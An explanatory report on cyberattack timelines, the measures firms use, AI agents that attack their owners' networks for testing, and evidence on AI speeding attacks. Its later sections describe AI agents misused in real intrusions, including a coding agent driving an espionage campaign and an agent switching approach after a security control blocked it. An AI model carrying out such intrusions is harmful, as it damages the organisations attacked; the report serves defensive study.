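# AI agents that attack their owner's network, and the evidence that AI has shortened cyberattacks

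## What attack timelines are and what it means to attack one's own network

An attack timeline is how long a cyberattack takes from one named event to another, such as from the publication of a software flaw to the first attack that uses it. In 2026 AI laboratories and security companies began to argue that attackers with AI have shortened these timelines so much that a yearly security test, or a human analyst working through alerts, comes too late. They propose that organisations use AI agents to attack their own systems continuously, and repair whatever the agents find.

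Fabian (2026), who heads Google's red teams (staff who attack Google to test it), wrote in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* that AI agents often reach their goal before a human analyst has had time to review the alert. In *An open letter for a global surge in cyber defense*, from the same month, OpenAI asked security companies to test defences continuously. Whether attacks have become faster depends a good deal on which part of an attack is timed.

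### From break-in to repair

An intruder usually gets in through a flaw in software that faces the internet, or by stealing a password or tricking someone into revealing one. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Of the intrusions Mandiant handled in 2025, 32% began with an attack on a software flaw, 11% with a deceptive phone call and 6% with a deceptive email. An exploit is the code or procedure that turns a flaw into access. Once a flaw is public, it normally has an entry, called a CVE, in a shared catalogue, and the software's maker may have released a fix, called a patch. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the maker has released a patch.

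At this point the intruder has a foothold, meaning control of one machine or one account. It may be a receptionist's laptop, worth little in itself, so the intruder looks at what the laptop can reach, collects any passwords stored on it, and logs in to the next machine. Security people call this lateral movement. The intruder continues until reaching something valuable, such as the customer database, the backups or an administrator's account, and then does the damage. Ransomware gangs encrypt the files and demand payment, while spies copy them and try to leave everything looking normal.

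In Mandiant's 2025 cases, victims found the first evidence of the intrusion themselves 52% of the time and heard about it from a third party 34% of the time. In the remaining 14%, the attackers told them, as ransom gangs must do to demand payment. The victim then has to evict the intruder and close the way in. Strictly speaking, remediation covers fixing the weakness, deploying the fix everywhere and confirming that it works.

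### Five clocks

"Timeline" can mean any of five intervals in this story.

The earliest timeline in an attack runs from finding a flaw to having a working exploit. Its length has long depended on skilled labour. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that a shortage of this labour limited attackers to pursuing a few valuable targets or using generic tools against thousands, and that AI agents remove this constraint.

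Time-to-exploit is the time from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack. Two firms use the term but start counting at different points, and their results differ widely. The security firm Flashpoint counts from disclosure and gets an average of 44 days for 2025, according to Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *From 745 days to 44*. Google's analysts count from the patch and get an estimated minus seven days for the same year, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The negative value means that attacks began, on average, before a patch was available. The two firms probably also count different sets of flaws.

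Breakout time is the time an intruder takes to move from the first foothold to another system. The security company CrowdStrike popularised the measure, and its *2026 Global Threat Report* gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025.

Dwell time usually means how long an intruder is present before anyone detects it. Fabian instead uses the term for the interval between gaining a foothold and "moving on objectives", and writes that this interval is collapsing. Mandiant found that dwell time in the usual sense rose in 2025, which does not contradict Fabian's claim because the two intervals are different.

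The fifth interval runs from disclosure to repair. Defenders tend to stop measuring it too early, since an engineer can merge a patch into the source code well before every machine is running it. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* reports that the company found such a gap when it checked its own repairs. In a survey by the software vendor Automox, cited in Cloud Security Alliance's *Mean time to breach*, half of the organisations either needed five days or more to patch or could not say how long they took.

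Two of these intervals begin with a disclosure and a third with the discovery of a flaw, so only breakout time and dwell time apply to an intrusion that starts with a stolen password.

### One intrusion, told twice

An invented case shows how much attack timelines can differ. On 2 March the maker of a remote-login gateway discloses a flaw and releases a fix. A ransomware gang studies the fix and has a working exploit on 10 March. On 12 March it breaks into a freight company, the first victim anywhere. It reaches the company's file server on 14 March and encrypts everything on 20 March, when the company discovers the attack. By 23 March the staff have patched the gateway and checked that the patch works.

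Now suppose a different intruder, more patient and with better tools, had got in first. It has an exploit on 3 March, enters on 4 March and reaches the file server twenty minutes later. Instead of encrypting files, it uses employees' real accounts to copy contracts, a few at a time. The company patches the gateway on 23 March as before, which keeps new intruders out but doesn't remove this one. On 3 May, a clerk asks why the system shows her logging in at four in the morning.

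| Interval | Ransomware gang | Patient intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw to working exploit | 8 days | 1 day |
| Disclosure to first attack | 10 days | 2 days |
| Foothold to spread | 2 days | 20 minutes |
| Foothold to detection | 8 days | 60 days |
| Disclosure to repair | 21 days | 21 days |

One could use the right-hand column to report either that attackers now strike five times sooner or that they now stay more than seven times as long. The company's defences are the same in both versions. The gang's short dwell time doesn't show that the defences worked, because the gang ended it by encrypting the files.

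Measures of real attacks can also move in opposite directions. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that the median time between one criminal group's break-in and its hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, while median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14 in the latest year. The report links the longer stays to espionage and to North Korean IT workers hired under false pretences. It links the faster hand-offs to closer business ties, with the first group now installing the second group's tools during the break-in. That practice would shorten the interval even without AI.

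### The older ways of testing

Organisations attacked their own networks long before AI agents existed. The cheapest method is vulnerability scanning. A scanner contacts each machine, identifies the software and version it is running, and checks them against a library of known flaws. *Vulnerability scanning tools and services*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends scanning infrastructure at least once a month. Companies covered by the payment-card industry's security standard must scan at least every three months, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *For vulnerability scans, what is meant by "quarterly"*.

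Scanners are fast, but they assess each flaw separately. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a 2008 manual from the US standards agency, warns that several low-risk flaws can add up to a serious one and that a scanner will rate each as minor, leaving the assessor "falsely confident". Scanners also report many flaws that don't exist, so an expert has to interpret the results.

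A penetration test goes further than a scan by breaking in. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* defines it as an attempt to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". NIST divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, managers approve the scope, which sets the systems and actions the test may include. In the attack phase, testers exploit a flaw to confirm that it is real, which a scan does not do. In NIST's model, testers then return to discovery, because each successful attack shows them something new to examine.

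Penetration testing takes skilled people and time, and it can crash systems, so organisations tend to do it yearly, even though a network can change a lot between tests. NHS Digital's *Data Security Standard 9* tells English health organisations to run a penetration test at least annually, and the US federal law that NIST quotes requires agencies to test their security measures "no less than annually".

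The red-team exercise has a broader target. NIST's *red team exercise* glossary entry defines it as a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's mission or business processes. The US government's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced by ATO Pathways, adds that the exercise examines the organisation's ability to defend itself, and that the attackers may use emails, phone calls and conversation as well as software. Often only senior management knows it is happening. Such exercises are rarer still. FMA's *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, explains that under DORA, the European Union's rules on digital resilience in finance, firms must test critical systems at least yearly. Tests modelled on real attackers are required only about every three years, and only for firms classed as critical.

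Schneider's *What is breach and attack simulation?* describes software that automatically and continuously replays real attackers' known techniques to test whether an organisation's security tools respond. So continuous self-attack was not in itself new in 2026.

### What an AI agent adds

What's new is that the software chooses its next step based on what it has just found. Zhuo and colleagues write that existing automated tools exploit known flaws by following rules written in advance, whereas an agent adapts to unfamiliar systems and looks for new ways to attack them.

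*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a system built around a large language model that plans, uses software tools, acts in an outside environment, observes the result and adapts what it does next. The survey divides an agent's work into eight stages. The agent reads the task, retrieves relevant stored information, reasons about it and plans. It then chooses an action, carries it out, reads the result and evaluates its own output, and it uses that evaluation in its next round of reasoning. Simple agents skip some stages, while others may repeat the middle stages many times within a single plan.

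Suppose a test reaches a file server that holds an old handover note mentioning a backup account. A script with no rule about handover notes would skip it, but an agent can read the note, judge that the account may still be live, check that the account is within scope, try it, and revise the plan based on the result. NIST represents this step as an arrow from attack back to discovery, and until recently only human testers carried it out.

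An attacking agent is an AI system that plans and carries out authorised attack steps against its owner's systems. Shahriar and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy: an agent that only recommends (level 0), one that assists a human operator (level 1), one that carries out parts of the work alone but needs approval at critical points (level 2), and one that runs from start to finish with little or no human involvement (level 3). Autonomy is separate from capability, so the same model can operate at level 1 in one company and level 3 in another.

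### Three jobs that share a name

People who say that a company should "attack itself with AI" may have any of three jobs in mind.

One is searching the company's own code for flaws. The agent reads source code, tries to reproduce a suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the system, and drafts a patch. Most of what OpenAI describes as its "Defense Factory" is this kind of work, done in test environments that the company creates for each run and then discards. Nobody needs to touch the live network until the fix goes in. When this works, the company can remove a flaw before outsiders learn of it, or at least shorten the time between disclosure and repair.

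Intruders exploit more than flaws in code, though. *The Defender's Window*, an essay by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, lists as a separate task the continuous probing of products and infrastructure for routes an attacker could take: wrong settings, accounts with more privileges than they need, and systems that trust each other by accident. Brockman asked an AI model to assess his personal website, and in about fifteen minutes it reported 13 issues. One was an outdated software library. Others were configuration problems that a search of the site's source code would not have found, such as mail settings that let strangers forge messages from his address. Probing a live network can remove the routes along which an intruder would spread. But it also means running an agent against systems that people are using, and NIST's warning about damage applies to AI agents as much as to human testers.

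The remaining job is to imitate an attacker to find out whether anyone notices. Fabian wants red teams to build agents for this. He asks whether detection runs close enough to real time to catch a malicious agent, whether the response has to wait for a human, and whether defenders can tell an attacker's agent from the ones their own employees use. Such an exercise measures time, above all dwell time, and can be well worth running even if it finds no new flaw.

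One agent may be able to do both network jobs, but probably not in the same run. To cover a whole network, it should be quick and thorough, and the security staff should know about it so that they don't shut it down. To test detection, the staff must not know about it, and if the agent is imitating a stealthy attacker, it also has to limit its activity. According to NIST's manual, covert testers slow their scans to stay "under the radar" and miss many vulnerabilities as a result.

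## Records of exploited flaws: how soon attacks follow disclosure

To calculate time-to-exploit, an analyst needs the date of a flaw's CVE or patch and the date of the first attack that used the flaw. The first date is easy to look up, but the second is harder to find because someone has to notice an attack, work out which flaw the attacker used and report it. This can take months, and for some flaws it never happens. Public records therefore show the earliest known attack, and the real first attack may have come sooner.

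The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), which are flaws with evidence of use in real attacks. The security firm VulnCheck keeps its own list and also runs vulnerable machines, which it calls canaries, to see what attackers try on them. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the canaries recorded attacks on 61 of the flaws that VulnCheck had newly listed. CISA had added only 12 of those 61 to its catalogue. Analysts using sound methods can therefore get different results because they started from different lists.

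### A mean of minus seven days

According to Help Net Security, Google's analysts put the mean time-to-exploit, counted from the patch's release, at 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. Kutscher takes the negative figure to mean that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch is even released". A negative mean alone doesn't establish that, though it may well be true.

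A single very early attack can make the mean delay between patch and first attack negative, even if attackers use most flaws no earlier than the day of the patch. In an invented example with five flaws, the delays are −60, −10, 0, 5 and 30 days, where negative numbers mean the attack came before the patch. The mean is −7 days and the median, or middle value, is 0. Without the earliest attack, the mean would be 6.25 days. Kutscher announced Google's figure without giving a median or the number of flaws behind it, so readers can't tell how much a few early attacks affect the figure.

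Late discovery also moves the mean. Suppose an investigator goes back through old logs and finds that attackers began using the second flaw 60 days before the patch, not 10. The mean drops from −7 to −17 while the median stays at 0, although the attackers' behaviour has not changed. In a real case, customers of Oracle's E-Business Suite, a set of business programs, received extortion emails in September 2025, and Mandiant then found successful attacks from as early as August. Investigators will probably never discover some other first attacks. Kutscher describes intruders who stayed for nearly 400 days using a backdoor named BRICKSTORM. Organisations commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder, they have no record of how the break-in happened.

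The share of zero-days among exploited flaws can matter even more. If attackers always exploited zero-days 40 days before the patch and other flaws 75 days after it, the mean would be 63.5 days with one zero-day in every ten exploited flaws, and −5.5 days with seven in ten. That drop is nearly as large as the whole change in Google's series, even though attackers in this example never get quicker at turning a patch into an attack.

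Zero-days seem to have contributed to the real figures. Kutscher mentions their increasing use, and Help Net Security reports that the three flaws Mandiant's investigators encountered most often in 2025 were all zero-days. Patching within hours stops attackers who develop their attack from the patch, but not those who got in before the patch existed. Some flaws attract both kinds of attacker. At least two groups attacked Microsoft's SharePoint server software before Microsoft released patches in late July 2025, and three more attacked it afterwards. A data series that records only the first attack on each flaw would include SharePoint as one zero-day and omit the three later groups, which a quick patch could have stopped.

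### VulnCheck's falling median

VulnCheck's data run to the end of June 2026, later than any other record discussed here. Garrity took the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026 and counted the days from each CVE's publication to the earliest evidence of an attack. The median was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. But the share of flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication fell from 28.93% to 23.43%.

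The full spread of delays shows how this happened. The shares below come from the counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). The middle column almost certainly describes 2025, because its underlying counts add up to 884, the number of flaws that VulnCheck (2026) added to its list that year.

| First known attack, counted from CVE publication | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
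|---|---|---|
| Same day or earlier | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 years later | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| More than 2 years later | 25.8% | 18.6% |

In both periods, attackers had used about 38% of the flaws before publication or within a month after it. The biggest drop is in the bottom row, among flaws that had been public for more than two years before anyone recorded an attack. The median is in the 32-to-365-day row in both periods. Having fewer old flaws lowers the median even if nobody attacks new flaws any sooner, which probably explains much of the fall from 120 days to 80.

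The second row is stronger evidence of an effect from AI. It holds 75 flaws for six months of 2026, against 80 for all of 2025. If AI helps attackers turn newly published flaws into working exploits, the effect should appear first in this row. However, the first row shrank by about as much, and a flaw can move from the first row to the second if the software's maker publishes it a few days earlier. The kind of software under attack also changed. Systems for managing websites, mainly WordPress and its plugins, made up a third of the newly listed flaws, more than in earlier years. Patchstack, a firm that monitors WordPress plugins, was the first to report attacks on 70 of the 495 flaws.

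Garrity also grouped the flaws by the half-year in which they were published and counted those with evidence of attacks within 31 days. He found roughly 200 for the first half of 2026, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. By that count, early exploitation was steady even though the number of new CVEs had risen sharply.

### Days until a flaw reaches CISA's list

The *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) from the security company Rapid7 instead measures the time from a flaw's publication until CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue. Among flaws with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10, the median fell from 8.5 days for those published in 2024 to 5.0 days for those published in 2025. The mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5.

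Suppose attackers exploit a flaw for 30 days before the software's maker finds out, and the maker publishes a CVE and releases a patch that same day. CISA lists the flaw five days later. Google would record a delay of minus 30 days, VulnCheck would place the flaw in the top row of the table above, and Rapid7 would record plus five days. Rapid7's median can therefore fall either because attackers exploit flaws sooner or because CISA lists them sooner.

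Rapid7 also leaves out old flaws. A flaw published in 2020 but first exploited in 2025 doesn't enter its comparison, whereas more than a third of the flaws in VulnCheck's 2025 data had been public for over a year. This difference explains much of the gap between Rapid7's median of 5 days for that year and VulnCheck's median of 120. Leaving out old flaws can also distort the trend. When Rapid7 wrote its report in 2026, there had been little time for flaws published in 2025 to be added late to CISA's list. If Rapid7 tracked the 2024 flaws for longer, their mean includes slow cases that the 2025 mean can't include yet.

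The number of exploited flaws in this high-severity group roughly doubled, from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025, and their share of all newly published high-severity flaws rose from about 0.4% to 0.8%. By contrast, Garrity's ratio of newly exploited flaws, whatever their age, to new CVEs fell in VulnCheck's data from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Both trends can be real, since VulnCheck also counts old flaws and minor ones.

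Rapid7's other sign of acceleration comes from EPSS, a forecasting system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a given flaw. The number of flaws that scored 0.7 or more but had not yet been seen in an attack fell from 338 in 2024 to 65 in 2025. Rapid7 infers that attackers now exploit such flaws almost as soon as they become visible. But the company also reports that average EPSS scores for serious flaws dropped considerably in 2025. Lower scores would mean fewer flaws reached 0.7, so the number could have fallen even if attackers were no faster.

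### How much of the change is due to AI

AI is probably not the main cause of the long fall in Google's series. The mean fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 64 days of that drop had occurred by 2024, before AI agents could carry out much of an attack by themselves. Kutscher writes that attackers are using AI to work faster, but that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches. He attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Rapid7 attributes the acceleration in part to AI and to a criminal market in which specialists break into networks and sell the access to others.

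Verizon, a telecommunications company that publishes a large yearly study of data breaches, makes a much stronger claim. Its press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) states that attackers are using AI to exploit known flaws sooner, "shrinking the window for defense from months to mere hours".

The basis for this claim is hard to find in the study. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 31% of them, up from 20% a year earlier, but this measures how often attackers exploit flaws, not how soon after disclosure. The chapter on patching measures how long defenders take. The chapter on AI uses Anthropic's data on banned accounts to count the techniques for which attackers sought help. Neither chapter gives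 a time-to-exploit figure, nor do the key findings in Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). The study concludes, more mildly than the press release, that AI mainly automates and scales up techniques defenders already know how to detect, and that defences need to keep pace with faster execution.

The study also contains evidence that many attacks come long after disclosure. Verizon's researchers looked at 991 flaws on CISA's list that showed some attack activity over the past year. For nearly half of them, they detected attacks on an average of 96% of days. Only a fifth of these constantly attacked flaws had CVEs from 2024 or 2025. For the rest, organisations had had about two years to patch.

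CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploited flaws more to organisations falling behind on patching than to AI. Yet the same article quotes Matthew Hartman, an executive at Merlin Group, who says the study confirms that AI has cut the time from discovery to exploitation "from months to hours". His statement evidently reflects the press release rather than the data.

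Garrity also tested whether flaws found with the help of AI are especially dangerous. He combined his own tally of flaws credited to Anthropic with a list from a research initiative at Berkeley, for a total of 1,061. By mid-2026 there was evidence of attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% for flaws in general. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic uses AI to look for flaws in important software, had reported 23,019 findings. Of these, 126 had a published CVE, and attackers had used one of those 126.

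These numbers are evidence against the fear that every flaw an AI finds will soon be used in an attack. They are less informative about attackers' own use of AI, because the 1,061 are flaws that someone found and reported, usually so that the maker could fix them. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to report it, and the comparison doesn't capture attackers who use AI to write exploits for ordinary flaws. The 14 may well grow, because many of the AI-found flaws were recent and attackers often start exploiting a flaw more than a year after its publication.

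VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives a ratio of 1.9% for the first half of 2025, so the ratio fell by about a quarter in a year. It fell because the number of new CVEs grew by 45%, not because attackers exploited fewer flaws. The number of newly exploited flaws was 10% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months.

AI had a clearer effect on the supply of exploit code. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,000 exploits for flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, and found that the number of such flaws with an exploit had risen 16.5% in a year. It attributes part of the rise to AI-generated demonstration code, much of which doesn't work or is fake. By the end of 2025, attackers had exploited about 1% of that year's flaws, so counting published exploits would exaggerate the threat.

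Most of these records are too old to show what the newest models can do. Google's and Rapid7's figures stop at the end of 2025, and Verizon's stop two months earlier. Only VulnCheck's figures extend past April 2026, when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and warned of what AI-assisted discovery of flaws could enable, and they cover less than three months after that. Garrity calls the impact so far "real but modest" and expects to learn more as stronger models become widely available. VulnCheck's and Rapid7's conclusions also suit their businesses. VulnCheck helps customers decide which flaws can safely wait, and Rapid7 sells services for finding exposed systems and responding to attacks.

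### Slower repair

Organisations have become slower at fixing the flaws that attackers are known to use. Verizon examined how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws on CISA's list that scanners had found in their systems. In 2025 the organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before. They fixed another 58% on only some machines and left 16% untouched. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

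One can't subtract these 43 days from VulnCheck's 80 or compare them directly with Rapid7's five. Verizon counts from when a scanner detects the flaw in a particular organisation, which may be long after the CVE came out. The figure also covers only the flaws that organisations fixed completely, about a quarter of the total, so it understates how long systems stay exposed.

Part of the reason is a heavier workload. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, written for the security company Qualys, describes defenders as "running harder than ever, and still falling behind". The median organisation had 16 flaws from CISA's list to fix in 2025, compared with 11 in 2024, and each flaw may be present on thousands of machines. Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion records, each covering one flaw on one machine. The number of these cases rose by 78%, from 296 million in 2024 to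 527 million in 2025, while the number of organisations stayed about the same. After 28 days, 27% of the cases were still open in 2024 and 35% in 2025. So organisations closed about 343 million cases within four weeks in 2025, nearly 60% more than the 216 million or so they closed in 2024.

Patching in the first week has hardly improved. In each of the four years that Verizon compared, between 60% and 70% of cases were still open on the seventh day, despite new tools and government pressure to patch. Verizon suggests that this may be close to the limit of what organisations can do with their current resources. If so, a fall in time-to-exploit from 30 days to 10 would hurt many organisations, but a further fall from two days to two hours would make less difference, because most of them would miss both deadlines. CISA's newest patching directive sets a three-day limit for the most urgent flaws,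 which few organisations have managed to meet across all their machines.

With so little capacity to spare, organisations have to choose which flaws to fix first. To find a rule for choosing, Verizon's researchers studied six years of data on about 1,000 exploited flaws. For each day, they recorded the time since the last known attack on a flaw and whether another followed within 30 days. The chance of a new attack fell by about half after 30 days without one, halved again by 90 days, and halved again by around nine months. After a year, it was about the same as for a flaw that nobody had ever exploited. The researchers suggest that a flaw with recent attacks may deserve attention before one that has been on CISA's list for months without any. The pattern makes sense if attackers can develop and maintain only a limited number of exploits at a time, and the researchers warn that AI could remove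 that limit.

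## Records of intrusions: how attackers use AI and how fast they move

Patching does little against an intruder who is already inside the network or who logged in with a stolen password. At that point, the intruder's speed and the time it takes someone to notice matter most. Incident-response firms such as Mandiant gather this information when victims call them in, and CrowdStrike gets it from software that monitors its customers' machines. AI laboratories can see what attackers ask their models to do.

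### Hand-offs and breakouts

In many criminal break-ins, one group gets in and another does the serious damage. The first group often uses a malicious advertisement or fake instructions that trick someone into infecting their own machine. Mandiant found that the median time the first group took to hand access to the second fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds, as the first group increasingly installed the second group's malware during the break-in.

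So the 22 seconds are roughly the time one program takes to load another, whereas the eight hours presumably included time for people to deal with each other. The second group can now start at once but may still wait for days, and the hand-off figure doesn't include that wait. The change matters most to defenders who used to leave a routine malware alert until the next morning. Kutscher advises treating such alerts as urgent. Of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, 30% began with an earlier compromise, up from 15% in 2024.

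Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to a second. CrowdStrike's average for criminal intrusions was 84 minutes in 2022 and has fallen every year since. The figures below come from the company's announcements of its yearly threat reports (CrowdStrike, 2024, 2025, 2026).

| Year of the intrusions | Average breakout time | Change from the year before | Fastest case |
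|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 62 minutes | −26% | 2 minutes 7 seconds |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | −23% | 51 seconds |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | −40% | 27 seconds |

CrowdStrike describes the last change as a 65% increase in speed, equivalent to a 40% fall in time. The average can only include intruders who moved to another system. An intruder who takes over an account in a cloud application may find the data there and have no reason to move. In one case in CrowdStrike's threat-hunting report (2026), a criminal group stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

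In February 2026 CrowdStrike credited AI with the latest fall in average breakout time. That September its chief executive, George Kurtz, told the company's annual conference that he had been wrong to describe the record 27-second breakout as machine speed, and that it was "human speed with better tools". *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reported the speech and noted that CrowdStrike's first published average, in 2018, was 1 hour 58 minutes. Breakout time had therefore been falling well before AI agents could run an intrusion. The drop in 2025 is the steepest of the three in the table, which is consistent with some contribution from AI, but also with better scripts or more stolen passwords.

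Kurtz also said that "breakout time is over", and CrowdStrike is moving away from the measure, though its executives have not agreed on a replacement. The company's president, Michael Sentonas, said that no gap is left to measure. That may be true of the fastest attacks, but an average gap of 29 minutes is measurable.

### Why dwell time can rise and collapse at once

Fabian writes that dwell time "is collapsing", while Mandiant, which also belongs to Google, reports that the median rose from 11 days to 14. These claims are compatible because Fabian measures the time until the intruder moves on the objective, and Mandiant normally measures the time until detection. They also cover different attackers. Fabian writes about agents that act for criminals, and expects ransomware gangs and sellers of access to adopt them first because such groups care about volume and can tolerate mistakes. Mandiant's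 cases also include espionage and North Korean IT workers hired under false pretences, and Kutscher reports a median of 122 days for each. A few more of these cases in a year can raise the overall median even if each kind of intruder stays as long as before. Kutscher thinks the rise probably reflects intruders' growing skill at evading defences. By at least one measure, victims did not become less watchful, since they found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before.

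However, Mandiant measured its 14-day figure, while Fabian gives no figure for the collapse. He concedes that there is little concrete intelligence yet on the agents that real attackers are building.

### What attackers ask a model to do

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had found the accounts. For each one, the researchers summarized the activity and matched it to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

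Most of the accounts used the model for preparation. Of all the accounts, 560 (67.3%) used it for help with malware, and nearly as many used it to try to make malicious code harder to recognise. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. In most of these cases, AI probably saved time before the break-in, which breakout time and dwell time don't measure.

These are the banned accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to identify techniques, so they are not a random sample of banned accounts or of attackers. They exclude people who ran an open-weight model on their own hardware and anyone Anthropic failed to notice. The records show what people requested from the model, but often not whether the resulting malware reached a victim.

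The AI chapter in Verizon's breach study uses an earlier version of the same data, covering 793 accounts. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved rare techniques. Attackers mostly asked for help with methods that defenders already know. Because Anthropic supplied eleven of its twelve months of data to Verizon, the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

### A risk score and its rise

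In the Anthropic study, the share of accounts that the researchers rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

The rating is a score from 0 to 100 that adds three things: how threatening the person behind the account appears, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and how much damage resulted or could have resulted. Risk formulas usually multiply such factors, so a zero in any one makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that incomplete cases would still count. For example, if someone builds working malware with the model but has no known victim, the score still includes the intent and the malware. A high score therefore marks a case as worrying but doesn't show that an attack succeeded or was fast.

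The researchers acknowledge that better detection may account for part of the rise. The effect could be large, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers use the model in each half-year, and their behaviour doesn't change. In the first half, investigators catch 200 of the low-risk group and 100 of the higher-risk group, so a third of those caught are higher-risk. In the second half, investigators are better at recognising work inside a victim's network. They catch 250 of the higher-risk group and still catch 200 of the low-risk group, which raises the higher-risk share to 56%.

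Some evidence suggests that behaviour changed too. Requests for help finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while those for help with phishing fell by 8.6%. Both changes fit a shift from breaking into networks towards working inside them. But they are small compared with the jump in risk ratings, and the researchers found that the most common techniques hardly changed over the year. The median account used the model for 16 techniques in each half of the year.

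The 54 accounts that sought help with lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts, partly because the scoring gives heavy weight to such techniques. The number of techniques is only weakly correlated with the score (0.27) and explains about 7% of the variation. Attackers can now ask AI for techniques they would once have had to learn. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

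### Attacks that agents carried out

One case, the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and labelled GTG-1002, received the maximum score of 100. State-sponsored attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary penetration-testing tools and compromised government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. They used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts in the study. They stood out because the agent itself explored networks, exploited flaws, stole credentials and chose which data to collect, while people intervened only at a few key moments.

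According to Anthropic's original account, as quoted in CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire*, the agent carried out 80–90% of tactical operations "at physically impossible request rates". This compares the agent with humans only on how often it sent requests. A human team might have needed far fewer requests, so the rate alone doesn't show how many days the team would have taken.

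It is often hard to establish how much of an attack people still carry out. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* dates a campaign against Taiwanese government systems to July 1–4, 2026. The Israeli security firm Dream described AI agents that planned the intrusion and corrected their own mistakes with minimal human steering. Taiwan's digital ministry, which investigated the incident, instead described a mixture of conventional hacking and AI agents. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports both accounts, although the ministry's fits poorly with the headline's claim that the attack was fully autonomous.

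In October 2026 CrowdStrike reported on four attackers it had traced between May and August, all of whom used Claude Code. One of them compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations. According to Columbus, one agent in that campaign chose the next task and another carried it out. At one organisation, security controls blocked the agent's first attempt, and it switched to a different approach 29 seconds later. Seventeen minutes after that, it had extracted five scrambled passwords from the server that manages the network's accounts.

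In July an AI agent completed an attack on one of Amazon's honeypots, decoy systems that attract intruders, in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, said that the agent made no syntax errors and could respond in under half a second, faster than a person could have read the output. The attack was real, but a decoy has no security team trying to remove the intruder, so the same agent might take longer in a defended network.

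### Twenty-eight hours in the Netherlands

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer organisation that warns others about flaws in their systems, has published both the attackers' side and its own side of a September 2026 attack that used two zero-days in its helpdesk software. Muncaster (2026), in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*, quotes DIVD's statement that the attackers gained full control of the machine "in seconds, due to the agentic part of this hack". DIVD attributes the attack to an AI agent partly because the attackers' scripts contained notes in which the agent justified its own actions, which DIVD thinks a human attacker wouldn't bother to write. Techzine's *ARTEX* (2026) reports about 990 custom scripts within 26 hours.

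DIVD reports a mean time to detect of 19 minutes, 19 hours until its first response and nine more hours to contain the attack. The volunteers had to assemble in person. Because the response took 28 hours, it would have made little difference if the attackers had needed an hour rather than seconds to gain control. DIVD says its response team and the division of its network into separate parts limited the damage, but the intruders still copied data, including volunteers' email addresses.

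The 19-minute detection time is harder to interpret, because Columbus dates the attackers' entry to 21 September and Muncaster writes that DIVD noticed suspicious activity on 24 September. If both dates are right, the 19 minutes must have been counted from a point well after the break-in.

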